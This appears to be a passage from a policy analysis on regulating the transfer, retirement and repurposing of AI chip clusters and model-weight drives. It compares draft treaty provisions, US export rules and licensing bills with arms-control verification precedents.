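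The new link connects 150,000 chips across the two sites without adding any. If the chips worked as efficiently as they would at a single site, the 10²⁶ run would take under 16 days, but the distance between the sites would make it slower. If a different company operates the second site, it would also need approval.

#### Why movement and capacity are not enough

Leasing 800 chips to a restricted company gives it the use of 800 × 15,824 = 12.66 million TPP. The chips stay in their racks, and the customer logs in from abroad. A rule that covered only physical movement would not count this as a change. According to Legal 500, American export law worked that way for years, under advice that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement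 of its November rule, described the aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The BIS rule would cover this lease only if the cluster were abroad, whereas the illustrative rule would apply anywhere. Either way, a lease of 750 chips would come to 11.87 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and would need no approval on this ground.

A capacity test would put the checkpoint drive in the lowest tier, because removing it does not reduce the cluster's computing power. Yet the drive may contain weights that took all 100,000 chips weeks to train. If the repairer gets the drive running, they could copy a two-terabyte set of weights at 250 megabytes a second in a little over two hours. The draft treaty's transfer rule would not help, because it covers chips and not drives.

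An operator would rarely find it worthwhile to apply for permission to repair one drive. It would more likely destroy the drive on site, keep a record and give up the warranty replacement. This is a good outcome and costs only the price of a hard drive. If the drive had encrypted everything from the start, the operator could destroy every copy of the key and send the drive away, and would only need to keep a record.

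### Small changes that add up

An owner could evade a fixed threshold by splitting a large shipment into smaller ones. If a national rule required notice only for shipments of more than 16 chips, an owner could send out 15 every week and move 780 in a year without having to give notice. If they all went to the same restricted company, it would have 12.3 million TPP.

The draft treaty deals with this mainly by prohibiting evasion. States could not break up, hide or reassign a set of chips so that it no longer counted as a covered cluster. Groups of chips below the threshold could stay outside declared facilities only if they were not pooled or networked to exceed it, used for prohibited training or "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". The ban on rotation would cover an owner who kept fewer than 16 chips at each of several addresses and moved them around so that inspectors never saw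 the whole stock.

These prohibitions can cover schemes that their drafters did not foresee, but several of them depend on the owner's intent. Someone who sells 15 chips to a different small business each week for a year may be splitting up a cluster or making ordinary sales. To tell which, an investigator would need evidence of a plan, such as emails or shared bank accounts. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their 14-day notice rule has no minimum quantity and so covers every batch of 15. A country that copied the 16-chip threshold without the notice rule would not have that protection.

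With a rolling total, the owner's purpose doesn't matter. On the day of each shipment, the operator adds up the chips that have left in the past 12 months, including that shipment. The first batch of 15 needs only a record. The second brings the total to 30, so the operator must give notice or get approval before it leaves, depending on where it is going.

The method has its own loopholes. An owner could set up ten companies and have each send out 15 chips, so the total must include shipments by all companies under common control. Proving common control may require the same kind of investigation as enforcing a ban on evasion. An owner could also wait for old shipments to drop out of the total, but dispersing 759 H100s at 16 a year would take more than 47 years. Ordinary repairs are a more practical problem, because they would take a large cluster past 16 chips within days, and every further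 batch would then need notice. The regulator could let an operator file one notice for a whole quarter's returns to a named repairer.

The best arrangement is probably to use the rolling total for routine enforcement and keep the prohibition for deliberate schemes, such as the one involving the ten companies.

Export officials have used cumulative totals before, but for much larger groups than a single operator. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made it a condition of certain exports that a product's total shipments to China and Macau stay within 50% of the total shipped to customers for US use. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the total TPP in many countries for operators without special approval. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) warned that this cap had started a race between companies in the same country for the available quota.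 A rolling total for each operator avoids this race because one company's shipments do not use up another's allowance.

Increases in capacity need to be counted differently. If the regulator looked back only 12 months, an operator could add 9,900 H100-equivalents a year and have 49,500 more after five years without ever needing approval. The table therefore measures increases from the last approved level, however long ago that was, and giving notice does not reset the count.

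### Objections to the thresholds

One objection to fixed thresholds is that they will become outdated. As chips get cheaper for the same performance, more universities and small firms will own 16 H100-equivalents, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. If the number of operations needed halved every year, a hypothetical rate, then after three years 16 H100s could do work that takes 128 today. Counting in H100-equivalents addresses neither problem. It only adjusts for the fact that a new chip may do the work of several old ones.

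A regulator can revise numerical thresholds, and the draft treaty has an emergency procedure for doing so. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director-general could immediately change the limits on training or the size of a covered cluster. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could block approval. Sudden changes could also create problems for owners. If the director-general cut the cluster threshold from 16 to 8, anyone with two eight-chip servers in a room would immediately have a covered cluster.

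Policy can change a threshold faster than technology does. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than 24 million TPP without a licence as a low-volume order. Less than two years later, BIS set its limit for data centres serving restricted companies at 12 million. The two figures apply to different transactions, but an operator planning a five-year lease should not expect either kind of number to last. A yearly review with several months' notice would be easier to plan for, with changes at other times reserved for emergencies. Some parts of the illustrative rule would age more slowly because they don't depend on performance figures, such as the requirement for approval of an unencrypted checkpoint drive.

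A test based on risk would adapt better, but operators could not easily predict the result. Nuclear operators and their regulator still disagreed about such tests after decades of practice. An AI company deciding whether a new cooling system "materially increases risk" would have much less precedent to draw on, so it might apply for approval of every change or of none.

The regulator can reduce this uncertainty by taking responsibility for identifying unlisted risks. Under its November rule, BIS can inform a company that specified items need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a restricted data centre, according to National Law Review. A cluster regulator with a similar power could write to the operator to move an unlisted change up a tier. Until it did, the operator could rely on the table. The regulator would need to hear about the change in time, so it would mostly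 use the power on changes in the notice tier. A letter would come too late for a drive that had already left with only a record.

Operators could also have changes approved in advance. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would approve a set of small modifications before a training run began, and the developer would report any it made. The same approach would suit hardware. An operator could submit a yearly maintenance plan listing the spare parts it expects to fit and the repairers it will use, and then follow the plan without asking again. The regulator would have to read the plan closely, since a phrase such as "equivalent accelerators" might cover chips that are 2.5 times as fast.

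The strongest practical objection to an approval rule is still that it would cover routine maintenance. If 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster failed each year (an assumption, not a measured rate), technicians would replace about 14 a day. Nobody could review 5,000 applications a year from one site. The draft treaty would face this problem because it requires approval for every transfer of chips, even a box of failed ones going back to the manufacturer. Scher and colleagues soften the requirement with a presumption in favour of sales and transfers within or between member states, and they exempt emergencies from advance notice, but somebody would still have to process the notices.

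Under the illustrative rule, the 5,000 replacements would go into a register. The draft treaty would require states to update their registers at least every 90 days with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of all chips in covered clusters. Each update would include about 1,250 replacements, which a computer can check against the manufacturer's delivery records. If the operator used one repairer and gave notice of returns quarterly, officials would read four notices a year. A regulator responsible for 50 such clusters would read 200 a year, which a small office could manage.

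A light rule for repairs could let an operator declare working chips broken and sell them. The draft treaty removes most of the benefit by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. The illustrative rule has the same effect because it classifies the removal separately from the replacement, so an operator that wrote off 500 working chips would still have to account for them.

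A new regulator could also begin with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest as one option that states declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would match the workload to the number of trained inspectors. But it would also give owners of smaller clusters time to hide chips, and they could first buy the chips that large sites are replacing.

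## Should operators need approval first, and how would approval work?

Prior approval is worth the delay mainly when a mistake would be very hard to undo. If an owner sells 20,000 chips to a dealer who resells them, the regulator can issue fines but will probably never recover the chips. An owner that moves servers between two inspected halls, however, can move them back if the regulator later objects. The most detailed proposal would go much further, requiring approval almost every time a chip moves.

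### The draft treaty's rules on transfer and destruction

That proposal is Article V of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. States would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to bring their covered chip clusters into declared facilities and give the treaty's technical body the first register of the clusters, including how their chips are connected.

The 14-day notice and approval rule would apply to every transfer, and inspectors could watch the chips move. For transfers across a border, both states would settle the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency, an owner could move chips without waiting, but the state would have to report the move as soon as practicable, and the technical body would check that the move matched the report.

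Retired chips would stay on record until the technical body had certified their destruction. Each destruction would require oversight, follow an approved method and produce a certificate. Owners could not salvage or resell components from these chips without express permission. The drafters have not yet written the annex that will set out the approved methods.

The technical body would normally approve transfers within or between member states and refuse those to non-members. But the articles on transfers set no deadline for its decisions. States must give at least fourteen days' notice, but officials could take longer to answer, and the chips could not be transferred until they approved. Each member of the Executive Council could also veto the technical body's decisions so, on the draft's wording, China could block a sale of chips between two American companies.

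Article V does not require approval for repurposing a cluster in place. Instead, the draft relies on continuous monitoring of what the chips are doing. It has a clause that releases chip factories from monitoring after an orderly closure, but no such clause for data centres. A data centre would presumably come off the register when its last chip does.

### Which rules make sense without a halt

Scher and colleagues wrote these rules to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want development halted until it can proceed safely, which could take decades. *A Narrow Path*, another plan for policymakers, starts from the same fear of extinction. Under a halt, a few hundred missing chips could be the start of a secret project, so strict accounting is reasonable. Scher and colleagues accept that the political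 will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

A government needs less if it allows large-scale training but wants to know where powerful chips and unpublished weights are. It would still need the register, and it should keep counting broken chips as working ones, which only requires an honest owner to add a few lines to a list.

Requiring approval for every transfer is harder to justify, because officials would spend most of their time on routine returns. Without a halt, approval makes sense for transfers that take chips or readable weights where the regulator can't track them, and notice is enough for most others.

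Under a halt, watching chips being shredded confirms that the world has less computing power. A regulator that isn't enforcing a halt can accept a chip being either shredded or used at a known address. Its concern is false claims of destruction, which can hide a sale. It could watch a sample of the destruction and require certificates with serial numbers for the rest.

The ban on salvage is the hardest to justify. It would stop people from assembling undeclared machines out of spare parts, which matters a great deal if large machines are illegal. Where they are legal, it would force operators to scrap working power supplies and fans, and deprive older clusters of spares. A government could limit the ban to accelerators and the memory attached to them.

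### Lighter options

Under a notice-only rule, the operator tells the regulator what it will do and goes ahead. This gives the regulator a record with little burden on anyone, but the regulator can act only afterwards. Notice and wait, which American nuclear regulators use for dismantling reactors, adds a period in which officials can object. In practice, this differs from requiring approval when officials are too overworked to read a plan in time. The operator can then go ahead with a bad plan under notice and wait, whereas an approval rule would delay even a good one.

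Governments could also rely on the companies that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, refuse service. These companies already have billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to measure the computing used, without reading a customer's code. They would apply the same duties to an AI company that runs its own data centre.

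Such records would work well for repurposing, because the landlord could see in its own data if a tenant stopped answering users' requests and began training a model. But a usage record ends when someone unplugs the server, so it can't show whether the owner then shreds the server or sells it. Record-keeping can therefore replace approval for some changes of use, but not for retirement or relocation.

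One advantage of export control is that it already exists, with investigators and penalties. Licence conditions can also govern what happens after a sale. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes licence conditions, predating the November 2026 rule, that required buyer screening, stronger security and independent testing. Some also restricted remote use of the hardware by customers from countries such as China and Russia. But a government that relied on export control alone would have no say over most of what happens to clusters at home.

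### Other licensing proposals

The closest match to a general permit for changing a cluster is in the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The bill combines permits with hardware monitoring and emergency powers. For AI systems it classes as high-concern, it would require separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment. The blogger thezvi goes through the text section by section in *RTFB*.

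The hardware permit would cover one collection of machines, and the owner would have to apply again to substantially change or add to it. Officials would judge the application on the owner's customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against theft. Removing half the chips might well count as a substantial change, but none of those three criteria concerns where the removed chips go. The drafters seem to have had growing clusters in mind. The group's later version, Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits. This would save officials time, provided that they read the audits; Morgan Stanley did not read its movers' certificates.

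ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes licensing cloud companies and data centres with more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, to keep large-scale computing power out of unregulated AI development. About 101 H100 chips reach that threshold at 16-bit speed. Such a licence belongs to an operator, so it could help with resale if sellers asked any buyer of several hundred chips to show one.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced by five senators from both parties, set a threshold a thousand times higher. It would have required reports from data centres with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. It would also have made chip sellers ask foreign customers where they would use the chips and who ultimately owned the customer's company. The bill's review procedure covered the release of AI models, not changes in hardware. The bill lapsed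 a few weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### An approval, step by step

The procedure below is an illustration. Suppose the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster wants to remove 20,000 H100s and install faster chips. It plans to sell 12,000 to a university with a declared facility, sell 6,000 to a dealer without one, and shred the remaining 2,000, which no longer work.

The operator files one plan for all 20,000. It lists the serial number of every chip, server and drive, with a destination, a recipient and a date for each. It names the carriers and explains how the regulator can keep monitoring the hall during the work. For each drive that has held unpublished weights, the plan states how the drive will be purged and who will check the purge. It also states where any preserved copy of the weights will be kept and who has the keys. The plan names someone to answer questions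 after the work ends, since the project team may have moved on.

| Day | Step | If the responsible party does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Operator files the plan while the chips are still running | The chips stay in service |
| 7 | Regulator accepts the plan as complete or lists what is missing | The plan counts as complete |
| 21 | Waiting period ends for the 12,000 chips going to the university | Operator may ship them |
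| 45 | Regulator decides on the dealer and the shredding | The chips stay, and the case goes to an appeal body |
| 60 | Appeal body decides any case that the regulator missed | Operator can go to court |
| 30 days after the last chip leaves | Operator files a closing report | The chips remain in its name |

#### Time limits and silence

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would give officials 60 days to decide, although thezvi notes that its drafters foresaw that the agency might lack the capacity to meet that deadline. The Senate bill allowed 90 days. Both periods were for judging AI systems, either alone or together with machines. Checking serial numbers and buyers is simpler, so 45 days should be enough if the regulator already has an accurate register, though no deadline is realistic without one.

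The proposals set opposite defaults for when the authorities do not respond. Under the Senate bill, officials could prohibit a model's release only if they notified the developer within five days of finishing their review, so they could not prohibit it if they missed that deadline. Under the draft treaty, a transfer cannot go ahead without an answer.

In the example, the sale to the university can safely go ahead if the office doesn't answer in time, because inspectors can still find the chips there. The sale to the dealer should not go ahead without an answer. But if silence always counts as refusal, an understaffed office can stop a company from selling or moving its property without ever giving a reason. Sending late cases to an appeal body gets the owner a decision and makes the office's delays visible.

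#### Conditions and grounds for refusal

The regulator might let the dealer take 500 chips at a time and release each new batch once the dealer has identified the buyers of the previous one. But a permit issued to the seller does not bind the dealer. To make the dealer accountable for its part of the plan, the regulator should require it to register and sign the plan before approval.

Officials also need limits on their discretion. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would let them consider an applicant's reputation, and thezvi objects that they could then refuse companies they disliked or shut out newcomers. A hardware rule can avoid most of this by requiring every refusal to cite a ground from a short list, such as missing serial numbers, unpurged drives, a buyer whose identity the seller cannot confirm, or a destination that does not allow inspection. The list would be incomplete, but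 an owner who was refused would know what to fix.

The same bill has a form of less than two pages for low-risk AI systems. An operator that sells to the same registered buyer every quarter could use a similar form.

#### Emergency moves

An operator cannot wait 45 days if a river is about to flood the hall. The draft treaty's exception for safety and security is sensible but vague, because "as soon as practicable" could mean an hour or a month. A tighter version would let the operator move chips to the nearest declared facility or guarded store, but require it to record serial numbers during loading, notify the regulator within 24 hours, and either return the chips or file an ordinary plan within two weeks. The exception should never cover a sale, because an emergency rarely requires a change of ownership.

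The regulator may also need to act quickly, for example if it learns that an approved dealer is a front for someone else. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would let the president declare an emergency for up to a year, suspend permits and limit access to hardware, but an order to hold one shipment for a few days would usually be enough.

#### Appeals

Under the 2024 bill, a randomly chosen panel of three would decide each application. A company that lost could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi thinks this has the priorities backwards, because it is the company that gets several chances to win, even though wrongly approving a dangerous model is worse than wrongly delaying a safe one.

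The criticism also applies to chips, even though they stay in a monitored building during the appeal. If each body wrongly approved 5% of bad sales, independently of the other, a bad sale with two chances at approval would get through almost 10% of the time. One remedy is to let someone inside the agency challenge an approval before the chips leave. A reader quoted by thezvi says the bill gives a second official standing to contest an agency head who is not cautious enough.

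Appeals also need deadlines. The Senate bill required officials to explain a prohibition and give the developer technical feedback, which would help an owner correct its plan. But it allowed 90 days each for the review, a second review and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, plus up to five days to announce the result of each review. A developer that used every stage could wait 280 days, not counting time spent preparing its papers. This is too long for equipment that loses value every month.

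#### The closing report

After the work is finished, the operator files a report that accounts for every serial number in the plan with a receipt from the new holder, a destruction certificate or an explanation. The regulator compares the report with the plan and transfers the chips to the recipients' entries in the register. Any unaccounted-for chip stays registered to the operator. An operator that has lost 40 chips therefore has to keep looking, or admit the loss and pay a penalty.

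### When the owner runs out of money

An insolvent company may have no staff left to write a plan and no cash to carry one out. If its chips are security for a loan and it stops paying, the lender can generally take them and sell them. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing temporarily stops most creditors from collecting, but the person who manages the company's assets is still supposed to raise money for the creditors. The best offer may come from a buyer the regulator would refuse.

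Bankruptcy law gives a regulator some help. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about a bankrupt company's waste oil contaminated with toxic chemicals, the US Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that reasonably protects the public from identified hazards. A court might not treat a cabinet of unpurged drives the same way, and the ruling is about abandoning property, whereas a trustee would want to sell the chips.

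Some local governments already require a financial guarantee for clearing data-centre sites, which can pay for the work if the company no longer can. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* compares these guarantees with those that oil and gas drillers must generally provide. It proposes requiring any new owner to follow the existing decommissioning plan and provide an equal guarantee. The article is mainly about derelict buildings, but a guarantee for a cluster could work the same way.

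The sum need not be large. Suppose it costs $300 to list, purge and pack each of the cluster's 12,500 servers, and $3 million to guard the hall for six months:

12,500 × $300 + $3,000,000 = $6.75 million

These prices are assumed, but the total is about 0.2% of the 2025 cost of 100,000 H100s. Most of the benefit would come from having guards and technicians on site in the first weeks, when staff are leaving and creditors are arriving.

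Used accelerators attract buyers, unlike old oil wells, which nobody wants to take over. A guarantee would pay for the purging but would not stop a lender from selling to the highest bidder. The approval rule therefore has to bind whoever has the chips, including a lender that has seized them. A lender could register its claim when it makes the loan and file a standby plan that names acceptable buyers or an operator to take over. After a default, the regulator would only need to confirm that the plan was still sound. Lenders would probably charge more for such loans, because having fewer possible buyers would lower the price in a forced sale.

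A parent company's guarantee is worthless if the whole group collapses, and a sharp fall in demand for AI could cause many owners to default together while chip prices were falling. Cash in a separate account, or a bank's commitment to pay, is safer but ties up money. Ohio's June 2025 electricity terms for data centres of at least 25 megawatts require a guarantee only if the company's credit is weak, according to Columbia Law School. This spares financially strong companies the expense, but a company's credit can weaken quickly after it has installed the chips.

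Columbia Law School also suggests that a state could take over an abandoned data centre and use its computing power for public AI projects. This would keep the cluster in one place while creditors argued over the proceeds. But it would be expensive, and the state would need people who could run the machines.

A landlord's insolvency also puts its tenants' model weights at risk, because a liquidator may sell the storage before the tenants can access it. A cluster's permit could give each tenant the right to purge its data before any sale, with the guarantee covering the cost if necessary.

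### What approval would cost

#### Idle hardware and lost resale value

Owners will object that approval leaves expensive machines idle. Assuming the 18,000 chips for sale in the example are worth $10,000 each and lose 30% of their value a year, a 45-day wait would cost the owner about $7.7 million, or 4% of the chips' total value of $180 million. A 280-day wait would cost about $43 million.

The owner usually plans an upgrade months ahead, so it can avoid most of the shorter delay by applying while the chips are still earning money. If the new chips arrive early, it can store the old servers in a locked room on site. But it cannot make a buyer wait. Prices move quickly, and a dealer who agreed to pay $10,000 in March may offer less in May.

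The loss is more serious if the regulator refuses every available buyer, because the owner is left with chips it no longer wants and cannot sell. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather chips into monitored facilities by taking private property and paying compensation, as the Constitution requires. A regulator could adapt this idea by buying the chips at an independently assessed price after a final refusal. This would protect the owner and give officials a reason not to refuse lightly.

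#### Electronic waste

If selling is difficult, owners will shred working chips. The Basel Action Network, an American campaign group, estimated in 2026 that AI infrastructure could produce 617 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2025 and 2050, according to ChannelNews. This is 40 to 60 times what earlier studies predicted. The group attributes 15.5 million tonnes a year to data centres and another 16.2 to 30.7 million to computers, phones and other devices that people replace because of AI. The 617 million total averages only 24 million tonnes a year, well below the sum of those annual figures, so they probably describe later years.

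An approval rule for chips would affect only a small part of this total. The group estimates that servers and accelerators make up 13% of a data centre's infrastructure, and most of the rest is networking, power, storage and cooling equipment. If the 13% is a share of weight, AI servers would account for about 2 million tonnes a year even if owners destroyed all of them. The total is a campaign group's projection, and its larger component depends on how many people replace their phones because of AI, which nobody can predict well.

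Even so, 2 million tonnes a year is a lot of waste, and making chips uses energy and materials that reuse would save. A regulator can reduce the problem by registering refurbishers in advance. ChannelNews reports that HPE is developing a business to refurbish AI accelerators in Europe, and that the French maintenance company Evernex has begun a deposit scheme for AI servers and chips. A deposit would also help with tracking, because it would give the holder a reason to return the chip.

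#### Trade secrets

A retirement plan shows when a company is upgrading, how many chips it has and who its customers are. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their draft treaty could leak sensitive information. The draft would bar inspectors reviewing a training run from taking data or storage devices off the site.

Officials need less access than that to approve a retirement. They have to see serial numbers, destinations and proof of purging, but not prices, training code or the weights. The register is the greater danger, because thieves and foreign militaries could use a list of where a country's most powerful chips are. The regulator would have to protect it at least as well as the companies protect their own records, and keeping it off the internet would be a sensible start.

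#### Operators moving abroad

Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. An approval rule would give a government some control over existing clusters, because shipping one abroad would itself need approval, but no control over clusters that a company builds elsewhere from the start.

The choice of where to build probably depends much more on electricity, land and the supply of chips than on an approval rule. In the example, the full cost of a 45-day wait is 1.4% of what the 18,000 chips would have cost new in 2025, and the owner would pay it years after choosing the site. Unlimited delays or unpredictable refusals would be a better reason to leave. No one has measured either effect, because no country has tried the rule.

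#### Urgent security work

An operator that discovers an intruder has been copying checkpoints should not need approval to disconnect the storage, change passwords or lock the affected drives in a room on site. This should hold even if disconnecting the network also cuts off the regulator's meters, in which case the operator should report the gap in monitoring the same day. It should not shred the drives until investigators have copied the logs, because the logs may be the only record of what the intruder took.

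## What did arms treaties learn from checking destruction and conversion?

A regulator that has approved a plan to decommission, repurpose or relocate a cluster still needs to know whether the operator carried it out. Disarmament inspectors have long faced this problem with weapons factories, missile launchers and nuclear reactors. Arms treaties set out how thoroughly a state must dismantle or alter these before they stop counting under the treaty, and how long inspectors may return afterwards.

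### Converting a chemical weapons plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 members to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. The Convention's text, published by OPCW, defines a plant as equipment designed, built or used at any time since 1 January 1946 for the final stage of making chemicals for weapons or for filling weapons, along with the buildings that house it. A state therefore cannot exempt a plant by leaving it idle. Plants able to make less than one tonne are exempt.

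A state must normally destroy the whole plant, including its ordinary equipment and buildings. It can ask to convert the plant to peaceful use instead, but only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", according to the copy of Article V on the website Lewik. The request must describe what the plant will do, which equipment will stay and how the state will prevent any standby capacity to make weapons. If the plant is not already in civilian use, the state must also explain the economic need.

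The procedure comes from the Convention's Verification Annex, also published by OPCW. The Conference is the meeting of all member states, and the Executive Council is a smaller body elected from them.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request to convert a plant not yet in civilian use | The state | Within 30 days of its decision to convert |
| Initial inspection, then a report with recommendations | OPCW inspectors and director-general | Inspection within 90 days of the request |
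| Decision and conditions | The Conference, on the Council's recommendation | As soon as possible; up to 90 days of consultations if a member objects |
| Facility agreement, including inspection rules | The state and the OPCW | Within 90 days of approval |
| Detailed conversion plan | The state | At least 180 days before work begins |
| Agreement on how to convert and how to verify it | The state and the Council | At least 60 days before work begins |
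| Conversion | The state, with inspectors present | Originally within six years of the Convention's start |

The state must destroy all specialised equipment and remove any building features that distinguish the plant from an ordinary civilian one. Afterwards, the plant may not handle chemicals on the Convention's two strictest lists. It may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the Council decides that this poses no risk to the Convention's purpose.

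Conversion may be reversible. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant that does not handle the most restricted chemicals, according to the text of Article V held by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. This standard is realistic because almost any chemical works could make weapons if its owner installed enough new equipment.

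For ten years after the director-general certifies the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and take samples. The state must also report each year on what the plant does. After the ten years, the Council decides what further checks to make.

In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts 97 declared production facilities in 14 states. The states destroyed 74 and converted 23, almost a quarter, even though conversion was the "exceptional" option. A chip regulator that allowed reuse only as a rare exception should expect at least as many requests, because its applicants would have more money at stake.

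Inspectors spend little time on follow-up at converted plants. In 2024 they visited two, both in Libya, which took 25 of the 3,530 inspector-days spent on all inspections and missions. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, says in an undated account that seven of the 23 converted plants remain under monitoring.

### Plants missing from the list

The count of 97 includes only plants that states declared. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and inspectors have been trying to resolve gaps in its declarations since 2014. The director-general told member states in November 2025 that Syria's former government had "continuously but unsuccessfully tried to mislead" his staff about the extent of its programme (OPCW, 2025).

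That government fell in December 2024, which gave inspectors much better access. The OPCW (2025) reported that by July 2025 a team had visited four declared facilities and five other places with suspected links to the programme. At least two of the places visited that year may be sites that Syria should have declared, according to a briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By then, conflict in the region had put further visits on hold.

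Inspectors can watch a state destroy every item on its list and still miss a plant the state left off. The Convention partly addresses this by making states declare any production equipment they have sent or received since 1946. They must also say who received it and where it is now, if they know. For transfers before 1970, states may give whatever information survives and explain the gaps. A new chip register would need a similar rule, because owners will have sold many chips before it opens and even incomplete sales records would give investigators leads.

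A member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site that another member has not declared. No state asked for one in 2024. A national chip regulator would find it easier to inspect undeclared sites, because it could seek a search warrant without accusing a foreign government.

### Submarine tubes and bombers

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had a less demanding conversion rule. It limited each country to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, of which 700 could be deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A launcher or bomber stopped counting toward these limits once the country had altered it so that it could no longer use nuclear arms.

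The United States removed 97 items from its total this way: 41 B-52H bombers and 56 launch tubes for Trident II missiles, four on each of 14 submarines. In *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018), arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig wrote that, as he understood it, the Navy took out the gas generators that push a missile from its tube and bolted the covers shut. He had fewer details about the bombers, but thought the main issue was a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft.

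In February 2018 Russia said it "could not confirm" that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of using nuclear arms, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States had just declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so adding back the disputed ones would have put it well over the limit:

800 + 56 + 41 = 897

According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials replied that they had followed rules Russia had agreed to and that the treaty did not require irreversible conversion. They also argued that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes while the treaty was in force.

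Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, because the treaty said each side must be able to confirm the results of the other's conversions. He became less sure after a reader sent him the treaty's section on submarine launchers. It let the converting country use any of several listed methods, including making the tube too short or narrow for a missile and removing parts such as the gas generator. If a method was ambiguous, the converting country had to demonstrate it, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince the other side.

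The American position fits this wording better. But Russia had found a real gap, because the treaty gave Russia the right to confirm the results but no way to settle the matter if it could not confirm them.

The earlier START treaty was more exact. For some mobile missiles, it required the launch canister to be cut into two roughly equal pieces, or into three with the end pieces at least 1.5 metres long. The leader of the inspection team and an escort from the host country then confirmed the team's observations in a written report, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) calls the newer treaty's conversion provisions "far less demanding". Podvig says the provisions changed partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START.

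Russia also objected to how the United States classified four missile silos used for training. The earlier treaty had counted them as training launchers, but the United States now called them "training silos" and left them out of its count, arguing that they could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed with the Americans, but thought they should show Russia why the silos no longer counted. An AI company could cause a similar dispute by relabelling a training hall as a test facility, so a regulator would need to check whether anything besides the name had changed.

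Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped providing the required data. Without that data, the United States could no longer report Russia's totals, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) attributes the suspension mainly to American hostility and missile defence. It also mentions "illegitimate steps" under specific provisions but does not name the conversions, so they were probably a minor cause.

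After the treaty expired, the US Air Force said it was ready to make its entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if ordered. Thirty of the 76 bombers can currently carry only conventional weapons, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. TRT World lists reopening the submarine tubes as another option. According to a single brief report, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), the Navy had already begun to put more missiles on some submarines.

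Russia was therefore right that the United States could reverse at least some of the conversions. Nothing here shows that it did so while the treaty was in force. But the assurances it gave Russia had depended on Russia's right to inspect, which ended with the treaty.

### Closed down or decommissioned

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors wider access, distinguishes closed-down facilities from decommissioned ones. A closed-down facility has stopped operating and no longer contains nuclear material, but the operator has not dismantled it enough to prevent its use. At a decommissioned facility, the operator has removed the structures and equipment essential for its use or made them inoperable, and the facility does not store nuclear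 material and can no longer handle, process or use it.

Once the nuclear material has been removed from a closed-down facility, inspectors have none left to measure, but the state could bring in new fuel and restart the facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps checking the facility's design and equipment until the essential parts are gone or unusable. Where an Additional Protocol is in force, inspectors can also visit a decommissioned facility later to confirm that it is still out of use.

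North Korea showed that visibly destroying part of a facility may not disable it permanently. It shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in 2007 and blew up the cooling tower in June 2008, but left the reactor standing. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and appears to have restarted the reactor in 2013 with a different cooling arrangement.

A cluster that is switched off and still in its racks, with every drive purged, would be closed down in the nuclear sense. Decommissioning in the ordinary sense also covers a cluster in storage, so a regulator could avoid confusion with a definition like this one, which is only an illustration:

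*A cluster is closed down when its operator has stopped all work on it and purged its storage. It is decommissioned when every accelerator has been destroyed, made permanently inoperable or entered in the register under a new site or holder.*

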